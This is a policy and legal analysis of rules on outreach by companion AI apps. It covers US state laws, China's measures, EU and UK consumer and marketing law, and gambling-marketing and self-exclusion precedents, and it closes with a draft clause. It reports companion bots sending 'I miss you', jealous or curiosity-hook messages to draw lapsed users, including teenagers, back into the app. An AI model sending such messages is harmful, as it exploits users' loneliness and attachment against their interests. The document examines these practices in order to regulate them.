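| Colorado | 2027 | Minors: no responses that simulate emotional dependence |
| Connecticut | 2027 | Minors: no companions foreseeably capable of listed harms |
| Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | 2027 | Added duties for minors |
| Rhode Island | 2027 | No added duties for minors |

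The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions such as business tools. A general assistant that starts messaging teenagers when they aren't using it may therefore be covered, even if nobody markets it as a companion.

More laws may follow. In late August 2026, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counted 98 chatbot bills across 34 states. In Congress, one bill had passed the House and two had cleared a Senate committee. A federal law could add to the states' rules or override some of them.

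### China's rules on dependence and exit

China's Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI services, in force since July 2026, regulate companion AI nationwide. They cover users' dependence on a service, their ability to leave it, and reminders after two hours of use.

The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published for comment in December 2025 covered the same subjects. It would have barred providers from designing services to create dependence or replace social contact. Providers of emotional companionship would have had to stop promptly when a user asked to leave, and users would have seen a pop-up suggesting a break after two hours of continuous use. English-language commentary often quotes this draft, so a compliance team should check that any wording it relies on comes from the measures now in force.

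A two-hour reminder is meant for someone who has been chatting for too long, and a right to exit for someone trying to leave. Neither obviously applies to a person who has been silent for three days. A rule on dependence is more promising, because a regulator could look at why the operator sends its messages and to whom. Under such a rule, an operator would find it difficult to defend a scheduler that concentrates on the most attached users, even if each message were mild.

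### Manipulation and unfair practices in Europe

The European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025, and it protects adults as well as children. The ban applies to an AI system that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three further conditions are met:

1. The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision.
2. It leads them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
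3. It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

An "I miss you" message could meet the second condition, and an experiment with a holdout group would provide the evidence. The third condition is much harder to prove. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot had no detectable average effect on emotional health. An operator would cite that result, so a regulator would probably have to show harm to a smaller group, such as strongly attached users.

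A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A 15-year-old fits the age category. A lonely adult doesn't clearly fit any of the three, though a regulator might argue that severe isolation is a social situation.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is probably more useful, because it does not require significant harm. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort consumers' economic decisions. The European Commission's guidance counts a decision to keep using a free online service as an economic decision. The directive also bans "persistent and unwanted solicitations" by email or other remote media outright. Linky's test account received dozens of notifications a day,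 which looks persistent. It is harder to say whether notifications are unwanted if the user agreed to them, perhaps in exchange for coins.

Britain has similar rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Competition and Markets Authority can enforce them without first going to court and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

The Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act to address dark patterns and addictive design, among other things. Its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so operators will have no duties under it for some time.

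### Is an in-character notification direct marketing?

If a message from a companion counts as direct marketing, European and British law already gives adults most of the protections that a limit on outreach would need to provide. The operator would generally need consent in advance, unless it could use a narrower exception for existing customers who can easily opt out. It could not conceal on whose behalf it sent the message, which could be a problem if the message is signed by a fictional girlfriend. The user could also object at any time, and the operator would then have to stop using their data for marketing.

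The operator's best argument is that the message is the service. A subscriber who pays for a companion that gets in touch has paid for those messages, much as a newspaper subscriber has paid for the morning edition. The argument is weaker for free users. When a free user returns to Seewa AI and uses up the day's ten messages, it asks them to subscribe.

In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered a comparable arrangement at Inteligo Media, a Romanian publisher. Inteligo sent people with free accounts a newsletter with links to articles that counted towards a monthly free limit. The court treated the newsletter as direct marketing, even though it contained legal news, because it had a commercial purpose. By the same reasoning, a friendly message from a companion to someone with a free account could also be marketing, though no court appears to have decided this.

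Whether a message needs consent also depends on the channel. The European consent rule covers "electronic mail", defined broadly as messages that can be stored until the recipient collects them. Emails and texts clearly qualify. In 2021 the Court of Justice applied the rule to advertisements that appeared in an inbox among ordinary emails, which suggests that its scope depends on how a message reaches people as well as on the technology. A push notification that waits on the lock screen is similar, but it is less certain that the rule covers it.

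British law defines direct marketing as advertising or marketing material directed to particular individuals by any means. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the law, excludes genuine service messages, but it judges whether a message is one by its content and tone. "Your payment failed" would count as a service message. "I miss you", sent to someone because they have stopped using the app, is much closer to promotion, and if the operator's own records list it under re-engagement, that could be enough to show that it is marketing.

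American messaging law offers less protection. The CAN-SPAM Act requires an opt-out from emails whose primary purpose is commercial, but exempts many messages that deliver a service the recipient has already agreed to receive. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act covers certain calls and texts to phone numbers. Neither was written for push notifications, which travel through Apple's or Google's systems to an app. So Seewa AI may be legally required to offer an opt-out from its email, but Linky probably isn't required to offer one from its far more numerous notifications.

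### One message to a 15-year-old and a 35-year-old

Suppose in August 2027 an app sends the push notification "I miss you, where have you been?" to two people who have been silent for three days. The operator knows that one is 15 and the other 35. Neither has said they want to stop.

| Place | The 15-year-old | The 35-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Very probably forbidden, as a prompt to return for companionship | Allowed, if the operator discloses that the companion is AI |
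| Oregon | Probably forbidden, as simulated emotional dependence | Allowed, with a notice if the user could mistake it for a person |
| California | Forbidden unless a parent has turned notifications on, and doubtful even then | Allowed |
| China | Depends on whether the regulator sees it as encouraging dependence | The same |
| EU and Britain | Open to challenge as an unfair practice or as marketing without consent | The same, but without the argument from age |

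Of the American entries, Oregon's is the least certain for the teenager. Its rule on loneliness and guilt doesn't clearly apply, because the 15-year-old never indicated a wish to leave. The state separately restricts statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe they are talking to a human, and lists simulated emotional dependence on the user as an example. "I miss you" probably fits that example, though an operator could argue that a clear AI label removes the false belief.

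An operator could also avoid most of Washington's and Oregon's lists by slightly rewording the message to the teenager. "I found out something about your favourite film" claims no feeling and doesn't ask for company. In the goodbye experiments, a curiosity hook like this kept people chatting longer than any plea did. California's default would still block it as a push notification, because that rule doesn't depend on the message's content.

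Under the American companion laws, the wording hardly matters for the 35-year-old, even if this user had told the companion, "I need to stop using this app." Washington and Oregon would forbid a reply meant to make a teenager feel guilty, but not the same reply to an adult. The woman who told Chen and Hiniker about jealous notifications from Character.AI was 21, so none of these states' limits on engagement would have covered her. A teenager who becomes attached at 15 loses these protections at 18, even if they are still attached.

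General consumer law fills little of this gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair practices, but it has to show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. An operator would argue that users can avoid any injury by turning off notifications in their phone's settings. The Commission could also allege deception, but a user who knows that the companion is software may not be legally deceived by "I miss you", even if the message gets them to return.

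### Objections to the limits, and some replies

The most common complaint is vagueness. In its testimony, *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected to terms such as "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment". It argued that courts would have to judge tone, context and intent, and that cautious companies would block harmless conversations. Pinto and Nalaschi (2026), writing for the law firm Troutman, also warned businesses about the bill's undefined terms, especially since private individuals can sue.

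The complaint is fair for praise but weaker for outreach. Reason Foundation asked for objective, testable requirements tied to concrete product features, and turning off push notifications by default is such a requirement. It also proposed a defence for operators that act in good faith, but the defence as drafted would not cover the provisions on manipulative engagement. Even with Reason's amendment, an operator would still have been liable for prompting minors to return.

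Free speech is a harder problem in the United States. A rule that allows "Good morning" but forbids "I miss you" depends on the content of the message, and courts examine such rules strictly when the speech restricted is protected. Gluck thinks that Oregon's limits on simulated dependence and romance may raise this issue. IAPP's *A view from DC* (2026), a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, says that in many ways these bills "seek to regulate loneliness".

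It is still unclear whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected. A state can reduce the risk of a First Amendment challenge by regulating when and how messages arrive rather than what they say, as California's default does, but a court may still block such a law. In December 2024 a federal judge blocked a California rule on social media notifications to minors at night and during school hours, partly because other kinds of apps could still send notifications at those times. Adam's Law could face the same objection because it also singles out one kind of product.

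Other courts have been more receptive to laws that protect minors. In June 2026, a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media, a ruling that Masnick and Gellis criticise in *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt. Washington's and California's companion laws, unlike Oregon's, contain severability clauses, so the rest of either law could survive if a court struck down one of its limits.

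The third objection concerns age checks. Washington's duties begin when an operator knows that a user is a minor, and Reason Foundation expects this to push companies to collect more personal information or to restrict all users. The rule could also discourage operators from asking about age, because one that never asks may be able to say that it never knew, provided its product isn't directed to minors.

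California removes that excuse but makes age checks more likely. Eichen and Leong report that when an age signal from the user's device isn't enough, operators will have to follow regulations that the state proposed in May 2026. These would not accept a user's own statement of age, but would accept facial analysis, government identification, or cryptographic methods that confirm only whether someone is a minor. Operators can avoid the checks by giving every user the protections for children. The protections on outreach would be a modest burden, since operators would mostly just have to leave notifications off. But a romance app would also have to take measures against romance, so few such apps are likely to choose this option.

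Businesses also objected to the cost. CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from a business coalition, called the California bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless legislators amended it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the coalition thought the bill's requirements were too prescriptive, and another group said they would disproportionately burden startups. The final law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its audits until 2032, but not from the rule on notifications, which costs very little to follow.

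The limits may also stop messages that help. Read literally, Washington's ban on reminding a minor to return for emotional support covers a daily check-in with a depressed 16-year-old, even if the teenager and their parents have agreed to it, because the law has no exception for consent. California's notification default works better here because a parent can turn notifications on, but a teenager who doesn't want to involve a parent wouldn't get them.

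## Which gambling rules on offers and marketing carry over

Most limits on outreach in American companion AI laws apply only to users under 18. Gambling rules mainly concern adult customers, and regulators in Britain and Australia have spent years deciding which messages and offers those customers may receive. Some of their rules would work for companion apps with little change beyond replacing the gambling terms, but others depend on features of betting that companion apps don't have.

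### Britain's opt-in for each product and channel

A company that offers gambling in Great Britain needs a licence from the Gambling Commission and must follow its codes. Since 1 May 2025, Social Responsibility Code 5.1.12 has required operators to let customers opt in to direct marketing separately for each product and each channel. The final wording, in the Gambling Commission's *Update and implementation extension to upcoming SR Code*, lists betting, casino and bingo as products, and phone calls, emails and texts as channels. Every option is off by default. Operators must offer the choice at registration and let customers change it later.

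The code's list of channels leaves out push notifications, but the code probably covers them, because it requires the options to include every channel the operator provides. A rule for companion apps should name push notifications, because they are these apps' main channel.

The code also lets an operator ask customers to confirm their preferences, but only with a single click to accept or decline, and without encouraging them to change anything. The equivalent rule for a companion app would ban the character from asking, "Are you sure you don't want to hear from me?"

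An earlier permission carries over only if it was specific enough. In one of the Gambling Commission's examples, a customer has agreed to receive all gambling marketing by text. The operator can keep the customer's choice of texts, but it must leave the product boxes unticked and ask again, because "all gambling" doesn't match the separate product categories. By the same logic, a user who once allowed "all notifications" from a companion app has not chosen to receive messages from the character while away from the app.

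An earlier version would have stopped customers from gambling until they had confirmed their preferences. Operators pointed out that this might force them to refuse service. The Commission had never intended that, so it changed the wording. Existing customers now see the question at their next login, and those who have already opted out don't need to see it.

According to the law firm Wiggin, gambling operators can no longer rely on the soft opt-in, British marketing law's exception for existing customers. The exception still exists for companion apps, so their British operators may be able to email paying subscribers who never agreed to marketing.

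### British limits on bonuses

A separate code, 5.1.1, covers rewards and bonuses. Its main new limit is on wagering requirements, the amount a customer must bet before withdrawing winnings from a bonus. The law firm Harris Hagan gives the example of a £10 bonus with a 50-times requirement, which obliges the customer to bet £500. The code now caps the multiple at ten, which would reduce that amount to £100. The Gambling Commission thought high requirements could confuse people and lead them to gamble for longer, and faster, than they were used to.

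Operators also may not combine different types of gambling in one incentive, such as a free bet earned by playing casino games. CMS's *Ban on mixed-product gambling incentives coming into force soon* quotes the new wording. Duncalf (2026), in *Reminder*, confirms that both limits took effect on 19 January 2026. Some older legal briefings give the original date of 19 December 2025.

The Commission considered going further and requiring that no incentive lead to "excessive intensity" of gambling. According to CMS's *Gambling Commission introduces ban on mixed product promotional offers*, the Commission dropped the idea, partly because the term was hard to define and partly because other controls already addressed the risk. Someone drafting a rule against "excessive emotional pressure" by companions would have the same trouble defining the term. A numerical limit, such as a maximum of ten, is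 much easier to enforce.

In the same revision, the Commission deleted a provision that had barred rewards that depended on gambling for a set time or at a set frequency. The deleted provision was the closest British precedent for banning daily coins like Linky's.

### Australia's ban on rewards for signing up

In 2018, Australia's federal, state and territory governments agreed on a National Consumer Protection Framework for online wagering. Since 2019, betting companies have been banned from offering a credit, voucher, reward or other benefit to persuade someone to open an account or refer a friend. They may send direct marketing only to customers who have expressly consented, and each message must include a working way to unsubscribe. Customers must also be able to withdraw winnings from a bonus bet without betting them again. This is stricter than Britain's rule, which lets companies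 require customers to bet the value of a bonus up to ten times before withdrawing winnings.

The states and territories apply the framework through their own laws, so an operator has to check the current wording in each. New South Wales, for example, also bans advertising inducements to gamble frequently. The national ban covers new accounts and referrals, so it does not rule out a bonus offer to an existing customer who has stopped betting. Companion outreach usually targets the equivalent group, existing users who have stopped using the app.

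### What happened when bettors opted out

It was long uncertain whether such messages change behaviour, because bookmakers tend to send more of them to people who already bet heavily. In *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026) tested this experimentally. They enrolled 400 regular Australian sports and race bettors who said they were willing to opt out of bookmakers' direct marketing.

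A computer randomly assigned about 60% of participants to opt out of betting marketing and the rest to carry on as usual. Those in the opt-out group had to contact every betting company they had an account with, refuse its emails, texts, notifications and calls, and send the researchers proof, such as a screenshot. In August 2023, both groups answered a survey every 48 hours for two weeks. The final analysis covered 227 people, just over half of whom had a moderate or high risk of problem gambling.

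| Outcome | Kept receiving messages (131 people) | Opted out (96 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets in two weeks | 12.5 | 9.6 | −23% |
| Spending in two weeks (Australian dollars) | $185.50 | $113.40 | −39% |
| Harms reported per survey, out of ten | 0.77 | 0.25 | −67% |

The harms were short-term, such as feeling distressed about betting. These percentages compare the two groups' averages. The NSW Government's *New research on wagering marketing and its impact on gambling harm* misreports them as shares of people ("23% of people placing fewer bets"), and other summaries may have copied the mistake.

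The results probably overstate the effect of the messages. The researchers excluded 151 people assigned to opt out who never sent the required proof, which left fewer than two in five of that group. People who contacted every bookmaker and forwarded the screenshots may have been more organised than the average bettor, or keener to cut down, and the control group did not have to complete a similar task.

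The two groups that remained looked fairly similar at the start. Fewer people in the opt-out group bet weekly on races (59%, against 70% of controls), but more bet weekly on sports (68% against 59%). However, the survey could not measure any difference in determination.

If all 151 missing people spent as much as the control group, the average reduction across everyone assigned to opt out would be 39% × 96 ÷ 247, or about 15%. A regulator that gave people an opt-out and left them to use it might see a reduction closer to this. A rule that switched messages off by default would reach many more people, so its effect could be larger.

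Rockloff and colleagues call their analysis exploratory because they had not registered it in advance. Participants reported their own betting and knew whether they had opted out, and that knowledge may have prompted some to take a break. The study did not measure other gambling, such as slot machines, where some of the money may have gone. The gap in the number of bets narrowed over the two weeks, although the gaps in spending and harm did not. Still, this is better evidence than any published on outreach from companion apps, for which no comparable trial exists.

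Studies that track the messages bettors receive also link those messages to more betting. Gambling Research Australia's *Direct and affiliate wagering marketing and gambling-related harm* (2024), the larger project that included the trial, analysed 4,020 survey responses over time and linked each additional message to more betting and more harm. Earlier work, which Rockloff and colleagues review, found that bettors who had received texts from bookmakers bet more often and spent more within the next 24 hours. These studies can't rule out that the companies were writing to people who were about to bet anyway.

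### Can a compulsive gambler consent to marketing?

An opt-in protects people only if agreeing is a real choice. An English case has tested this for a man who struggled to stop gambling. The man, anonymised as RTM, was a customer of Sky Betting and Gaming until about the beginning of 2019. He alleged that the company sent him an average of two marketing emails a day, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025). He sued for distress and the money he had lost, arguing that the company had unlawfully used his data and sent him marketing.

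In January 2025, the High Court ruled in his favour. Mrs Justice Collins Rice accepted that he had taken deliberate steps that indicated consent, and that he wanted the marketing and perhaps even craved it. But she found that his gambling problem had impaired his autonomy so much that he had not consented freely enough.

The Court of Appeal overturned that decision on 21 April 2026 in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd*, where Lord Justice Warby held that the test for consent is objective. The company must prove that the customer did something to signal agreement, such as ticking a box, and that this signal was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to prove what the customer was thinking, and for this purpose it doesn't matter whether that particular customer was vulnerable.

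His main practical reason was that no company could comply with the High Court's test. However good its systems, a company could never be sure that a customer was not secretly addicted or ticking the box on a blackmailer's orders. He also rejected a compromise, supported by both the company and the Information Commissioner, that consent could be invalid if the company knew or should have known about the addiction.

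A company that markets to someone it knows is addicted may still be breaking the law in another way, because data protection law requires companies to use personal data fairly. Warby suggested that marketing to someone might be unfair if the company knew that person's ability to choose was compromised. RTM's claim that the company used his data unfairly is still undecided. The company had accepted that it could not rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that does not require consent, to market to someone it had grounds to know was a problem gambler.

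The law may change again, because the Supreme Court gave RTM permission on 28 September 2026 to appeal on some of his grounds. The case summary, the UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026), lists the meaning of consent as the first issue but does not specify which grounds the court accepted. For now, legal commentary from 2025 advising businesses to consider each customer's state of mind is out of date.

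### Consent given to a companion

Under the Court of Appeal's reasoning, someone who agrees to messages because they are in love with a character has consented, and their longing to hear from it matters no more than RTM's craving did. This is an uncomfortable result for the most attached users, but the judgment leaves a claimant several other arguments.

The Court of Appeal said that customers must be able to choose without "pressure arising from the nature of the relationship" with the company. The court judges that pressure by the general position of the two sides, not by one customer's weaknesses. Warby saw no clear imbalance between a bookmaker and its customers as a group. A claimant could argue that companion apps are different because the operator sells every user a simulated relationship, so the pressure comes from the product. An operator would reply that most users don't become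 dependent, and could cite the trial by Kirk and colleagues. No court seems to have ruled on this.

How the operator asks may matter more. If the character says "Can I write to you when I miss you?", refusing feels like rejecting the character. A court could take this into account without establishing what anyone was thinking, because the request is in the logs and every user sees much the same words. A plain question from the company on a settings screen would be much easier to defend.

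Consent also has to be specific. In an earlier British case about the campaign group Leave.EU, people had signed up for a Brexit newsletter and were told they would receive information that might interest them. The tribunal decided that this was not consent to insurance advertisements. Someone who allows notifications to see a companion's replies has arguably not agreed to messages designed to bring them back after a week away.

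Companion operators also know far more about their users than bookmakers do. A bookmaker must infer a problem from deposits and losses, but a companion app may store a message in which the user says "I can't stop talking to you and I'm not sleeping". Warby thought that consent might not be unambiguous if a customer has disclosed a condition that casts real doubt on their ability to choose freely. It is unclear whether telling the character counts as telling the company, but an operator would find it hard to argue that it doesn't if its software searches chats for personal details to use in its outreach.

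### Where the comparison with gambling holds

Gambling operators and companion AI companies both contact people who have stopped using their services. In *Direct Marketing Experiences Among Individuals With Current and Lifetime Gambling Disorder*, a 42-year-old man described being offered 3,000 Norwegian kroner to come back, after which he would end up gambling 40,000. Participants who had distanced themselves from gambling tended to see such offers as manipulative, including ones they had once considered good customer service. Companion users may change their minds about messages in the same way, so asking them a week later whether they were glad to get one could be too soon.

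Bookmakers and companion AI companies can also both time their messages to suit the customer. A bookmaker can text just before a match, and a companion company can schedule a message for the evening when a particular person is most likely to reply. Both can learn from the customer's past behaviour, and both probably know more about it than the customer remembers.

The revenue comparison is less exact. The NSW Government reports that affiliates, the third parties that direct customers to bookmakers, have an incentive to target people who are likely to lose heavily. Companion apps also depend on a paying minority. But a subscriber pays the same monthly fee for one hour of chat as for a hundred, and the hundred hours cost the operator more to provide. An operator that relies only on subscriptions therefore has some reason to prefer light users, as long as they don't cancel. In-app currency and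 advertising bring the operator's incentive closer to a bookmaker's, because more use can directly increase revenue.

### Where it breaks down

A bet has a stake, so researchers can count what a customer loses. The Australian trial, for example, measured its effect in dollars. Someone who spends too long with a companion AI may lose sleep or time with friends, but there is no agreed threshold for how much use is too much. This makes it harder to justify rules as strict as those for gambling. Limits such as the wagering cap don't carry over, because companion users don't place bets.

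Companions can also help their users. In a trial of betting messages, researchers can treat any fall in betting as a likely gain, at least for people at risk. If a similar trial on a companion app found that people chatted 23% less, researchers could not tell from that result alone whether those people had broken a bad habit or lost some comfort.

Gambling-style rules would be harder to enforce against companion AI. The Gambling Commission knows who its operators are, can change its codes without a new act of parliament, and can take away a licence. A developer like Noé Campo can launch a companion site in three weeks without asking anyone. Legislators would have to put a rule for companions in a statute or build it on general consumer law, and a regulator would then have to find the operators. Legislators also can't count on the courts to extend existing law. In RTM's case, the Court of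 Appeal declined to broaden the meaning of consent to fill gaps in the protection of gamblers, because it saw that as a job for the legislature.

The most important difference is that a bookmaker's offer can be separated from the bet, while a companion's message is part of the product. The NSW Government reports that messages carrying inducements, such as bonus bets and matched deposits, posed the greatest risk of harm. The trial's results therefore apply most directly to companion messages that offer coins or pictures, and least to messages such as "I miss you".

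On balance, the comparison with gambling supports rules about permission for messages and their frequency, because these rules work the same way whatever the company sells. It is little help in deciding what a companion may say.

### A draft clause for outreach

The following clause adapts the gambling rules and draws on other sources where those rules have gaps. It applies to adults as well as children, and its numbers are starting points for consultation.

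*Outreach* means any message the product sends a user more than an hour after that user last wrote to it. Account notices are exempt if they do not encourage the user to return. If the user has chosen the subject and time of a message, such as a daily greeting at nine, only rule 4 applies.

1. **Separate opt-in.** The operator may send outreach only to users who have switched it on. It must offer separate choices for messages from a companion and for offers or news, and for each channel, including push notifications. Every choice starts switched off. The operator must ask in its own name, may not reward users for agreeing, and may not ask again after a refusal.
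2. **Frequency cap.** The operator may send a user at most one outreach message a day and three in any seven days, counting all characters and channels together. The user may set a different limit.
3. **Quiet hours.** The operator may not send outreach between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. in the user's local time, unless the user has chosen other hours.
4. **No claimed suffering.** A message may not state or imply that the companion is lonely, hurt, jealous or worried because the user is away.
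5. **No reward for returning.** The operator may not offer credits, discounts, pictures or any other benefit that depends on the user opening the app on a particular day or after an absence.
6. **Silence after one unanswered message.** If the user does not reply to an outreach message, the operator may not send another until the user next writes to a companion.

| Rule | Nearest gambling rule or proposal | Verdict |
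|---|---|---|
| Separate opt-in | Britain's opt-in by product and channel | Transferable |
| Frequency cap | A cap that Rockloff and colleagues suggest for betting messages | Transferable with changes |
| Quiet hours | Time limits on broadcast betting advertisements, mostly meant to protect children | Not transferable |
| No claimed suffering | None | Not transferable |
| No reward for returning | Australia's ban on rewards for opening an account | Transferable with changes |
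| Silence after one unanswered message | Britain's ban on marketing after self-exclusion until the customer decides to return | Transferable with changes |

A verdict of "not transferable" means only that the rule needs a justification from outside gambling law. Protecting sleep can justify quiet hours, and the rule on suffering can draw on the companion laws in Washington and Oregon, which already restrict such messages when sent to minors. An American legislature should probably put rule 4 in a separate section, because it depends on a message's content and is the most likely to fail a free-speech challenge. Quiet hours also carry some legal risk, because a court has already blocked California's limits on night-time notifications from social media.

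Of the gambling rules, the opt-in requirement needs the fewest changes. Users would consent to each type of message instead of each type of gambling, and operators could not reward them for agreeing, a ban taken from New South Wales. Companion AI operators will object that few people change their settings, so some who would enjoy the messages will never get them. Asking users once at registration, as British bookmakers must, would largely solve this problem.

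Rule 5 adapts the Australian ban on offers for opening an account so that it covers offers for coming back. It would end the daily coins on Linky, Paradot and Replika. It would also stop a half-price offer to a subscriber who left last month, though some users would be sorry to lose such offers. A legislature that finds this too strict could allow discounts open to everyone, whether or not they have been away.

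Rule 6 draws more on Meta's limit of one follow-up than on gambling law. British operators have to wait for a customer's own decision only after self-exclusion, whereas Rule 6 would make an app wait after a single unanswered message. If an app now sends two dozen notifications a day, someone who stays away for 30 days would get one message under the rule instead of 720.

Unlike Meta's rule as reported, the frequency cap also limits messages to people who reply, and it counts messages from all of a person's characters together. RTM received two emails a day, or 14 a week, so a cap of three a week would have cut them by almost four-fifths.

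The Maestro's question about soundtracks would still be legal if the user had opted in. Character.AI's jealous notifications would break rule 4. So would Seewa AI's email, because it says "I miss you", but Campo could delete those words and still ask once about the user's boss.

Operators would probably turn instead to curiosity hooks, messages that arouse curiosity without claiming suffering or offering an obvious reward. A ban on arousing curiosity would be as hard to define as "excessive intensity", and it would also cover much ordinary conversation. The clause does not ban these messages, but the opt-in, the cap and the silence rule limit how many a person receives.

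## Setting up self-exclusion for companion apps

The draft clause limits what an operator may send, but users can switch outreach back on at any time. Someone trying to stop using an app may want to make a decision at night that they can't undo the next morning. Gambling regulators offer this kind of binding choice through self-exclusion registers. A companion app could likewise block the user's access entirely. It could also offer message-only exclusion, which stops outreach but still lets the user open the app.

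### How a gambling register works

With a national register, one request excludes a person from many gambling companies. Britain's register for online gambling, Gamstop, works as follows:

1. **The person gives their details.** Gamstop asks for a name, date of birth, email addresses, mobile numbers and postal addresses, and sometimes for a fresh photo of an identity document.
2. **They choose a term.** Gamstop's *Register* offers six months, one year, five years, or five years with automatic renewal.
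3. **Gambling companies compare their customers with the list.** The block can take up to 24 hours to work.
4. **The companies refuse the person and stop marketing to them.**
5. **The person waits out the term.** Nobody can remove the exclusion early. According to Gamstop's *History*, it then stays in place until the person calls and asks to end it.

The third step is the weakest. The Gambling Commission warns that minor changes to someone's details may still let them gamble.

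Sweden's register, Spelpaus, has less trouble with matching because people confirm their exclusion with a national electronic ID. The Swedish Gambling Authority's *FAQ* explains that gambling companies must check Spelpaus whenever someone registers or logs in, and before sending any marketing. But a person without an electronic ID may have to wait; one who applied in 2024 waited about a month, according to Focus Gaming News' *Swedish ombudsman upholds complaint over gambling self-exclusion system*.

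Operators made more than 5.2 billion of these checks against Germany's register, OASIS, in 2025, according to SBC News' *German state records five billion gambling self-exclusion checks* (2026). That is about 165 a second. Checking each of the 68 million monthly users of English-language companion apps once a day would take about 25 billion checks a year, nearly five times as many. Volume alone is therefore unlikely to rule out a companion register.

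### Five registers compared

| Register | Coverage | Terms | Enrolment | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamstop (Britain) | Licensed online gambling | 6 months to 5 years, renewable | Personal details, sometimes photo ID | 614,738 people, July 2026 |
| Spelpaus (Sweden) | Most licensed gambling that requires registration, online and in shops | 10 days to 6 months, or open-ended with a 12-month minimum | Electronic ID | Just under 138,000 people, June 2026 |
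| Cruks (Netherlands) | Legal online gambling, casinos and slot-machine arcades | 6 months or more | DigiD, the state's digital login | 111,534 people, January 2026 |
| OASIS (Germany) | Nearly all legal gambling, online and on premises | 3 months or more | Form sent to the Darmstadt authority or any connected operator | 5.2 billion checks in 2025 |
| BetStop (Australia) | About 150 online and phone betting companies | 3 months to life | Phone, email and an identity document | 40,160 people, June 2026 |

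The Swedish total comes from a trade report, SoloAzar's *Swedish gambling market sees 5.1% growth* (2026). The OASIS figure is the number of checks, not the number of people excluded in Germany.

Many people choose long terms when they can. More than half of those on Gamstop's list took the five-year maximum (Gamstop, 2026). In Australia, counts in *BetStop* (2026), from the communications regulator ACMA, show that 38% of everyone who has ever registered chose a lifetime exclusion and 18% chose the three-month minimum.

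Most people who join Cruks, the Dutch gambling self-exclusion register, choose six months, according to Dutch News' *More than 100,000 Dutch gambling addicts sign up for a ban* (2025), but many register again. In December 2025, about 9,000 people left Cruks and 10,500 joined. *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen* (2026), from the Dutch gambling regulator Kansspelautoriteit, explains that some people leave and re-register at once because this locks them in for another six months. A short term can evidently serve people who want long protection, if it is easy to renew.

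Germany and the Netherlands also let others request a person's exclusion. In the Netherlands, relatives, legal guardians and gambling companies can apply. The Dutch regulator received 442 such requests in the second half of 2025, up from 161 in the first half, mostly because it had told companies that they were reporting too few customers. Of the requests it dealt with, 69% ended in an exclusion. Some of these exclusions were voluntary, because the regulator tells the person about the request and explains that registering themselves is faster.

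Rules on ending self-exclusion early also differ. According to ACMA's *BetStop* page, an Australian can apply to do so after three months, with a statutory declaration that they have received advice from a counsellor, psychologist or doctor. The exclusion ends seven days later, and any friends or relatives they have named as supporters get a notice.

Until 2021, a German gambling company that had accepted or imposed an exclusion also decided whether to lift it (Quack, 2024). German gambling companies now may not press an excluded person to return. They also may not offer a returning customer bonuses or discounts, according to pzvs.berlin's leaflet on exclusion by others, *Infoblatt Spielersperre Fremdsperre* (2025). Both bans would suit companion apps, where the character could otherwise press the user to return.

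### What studies of self-exclusion find

*Online Self-Exclusion* (Carran, 2025) reviews research showing that gamblers who exclude themselves tend to do better afterwards, as background to a recommended code of practice. In one Canadian study of 235 people, scores on a standard scale of problem gambling fell significantly during the exclusion and were still lower 12 months after it. In British Columbia, most of the improvement came between one and six months after enrolment. Some people gambled more intensely when they first returned, but this usually subsided.

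Many of these studies had no control group. People often exclude themselves after a particularly bad period, so some would probably have improved anyway. The randomised Australian trial of opting out of betting messages is better evidence on this point, despite its flaws.

Carran cites a pooled analysis of fifteen studies in which only about one in seven problem gamblers, and one in 40 gamblers at moderate risk, had ever used self-exclusion. Many had never heard of it, while others felt ashamed or denied having a problem. If strongly attached companion users enrolled at the same rate as problem gamblers, a register would reach about 140 in every 1,000, and the other 860 would still depend on messages being off by default.

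Exclusions also fail. Casino Guru, a company that directs players to gambling sites, received 597 complaints about self-exclusion between March 2021 and June 2023. These complaints show that something went wrong for some people, but not how often exclusions fail.

Some excluded gamblers move to unlicensed sites, a few of which advertise themselves as "non-Gamstop casinos". Focus Gaming News' *Sharp rise in gambling self-exclusions among younger people in the UK* reports that about 8% of people on Gamstop's list have used unlicensed platforms. That would be roughly 49,000 people on the current list. For *Kanaliseringsgrad på den svenska spelmarknaden 2025* (2026), the Swedish regulator, Spelinspektionen, asked people who had last gambled on an unlicensed site why they did so. The most common specific reason was exclusion through Spelpaus, at 13%, but this is only about seven of 53 answers.

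Users who exclude themselves from one companion app would find it even easier to switch to another, because no companion app needs a licence and there are several hundred legal alternatives.

### When losing a companion hurts

The strongest objection to self-exclusion for companion apps is that being cut off may cause harm. Carran reports that no study has found long-term damage to mental health from self-exclusion from gambling, though some people felt annoyed or restricted. That is only mildly reassuring, because few people turn to a betting site for comfort when they feel alone, as they might to a companion app.

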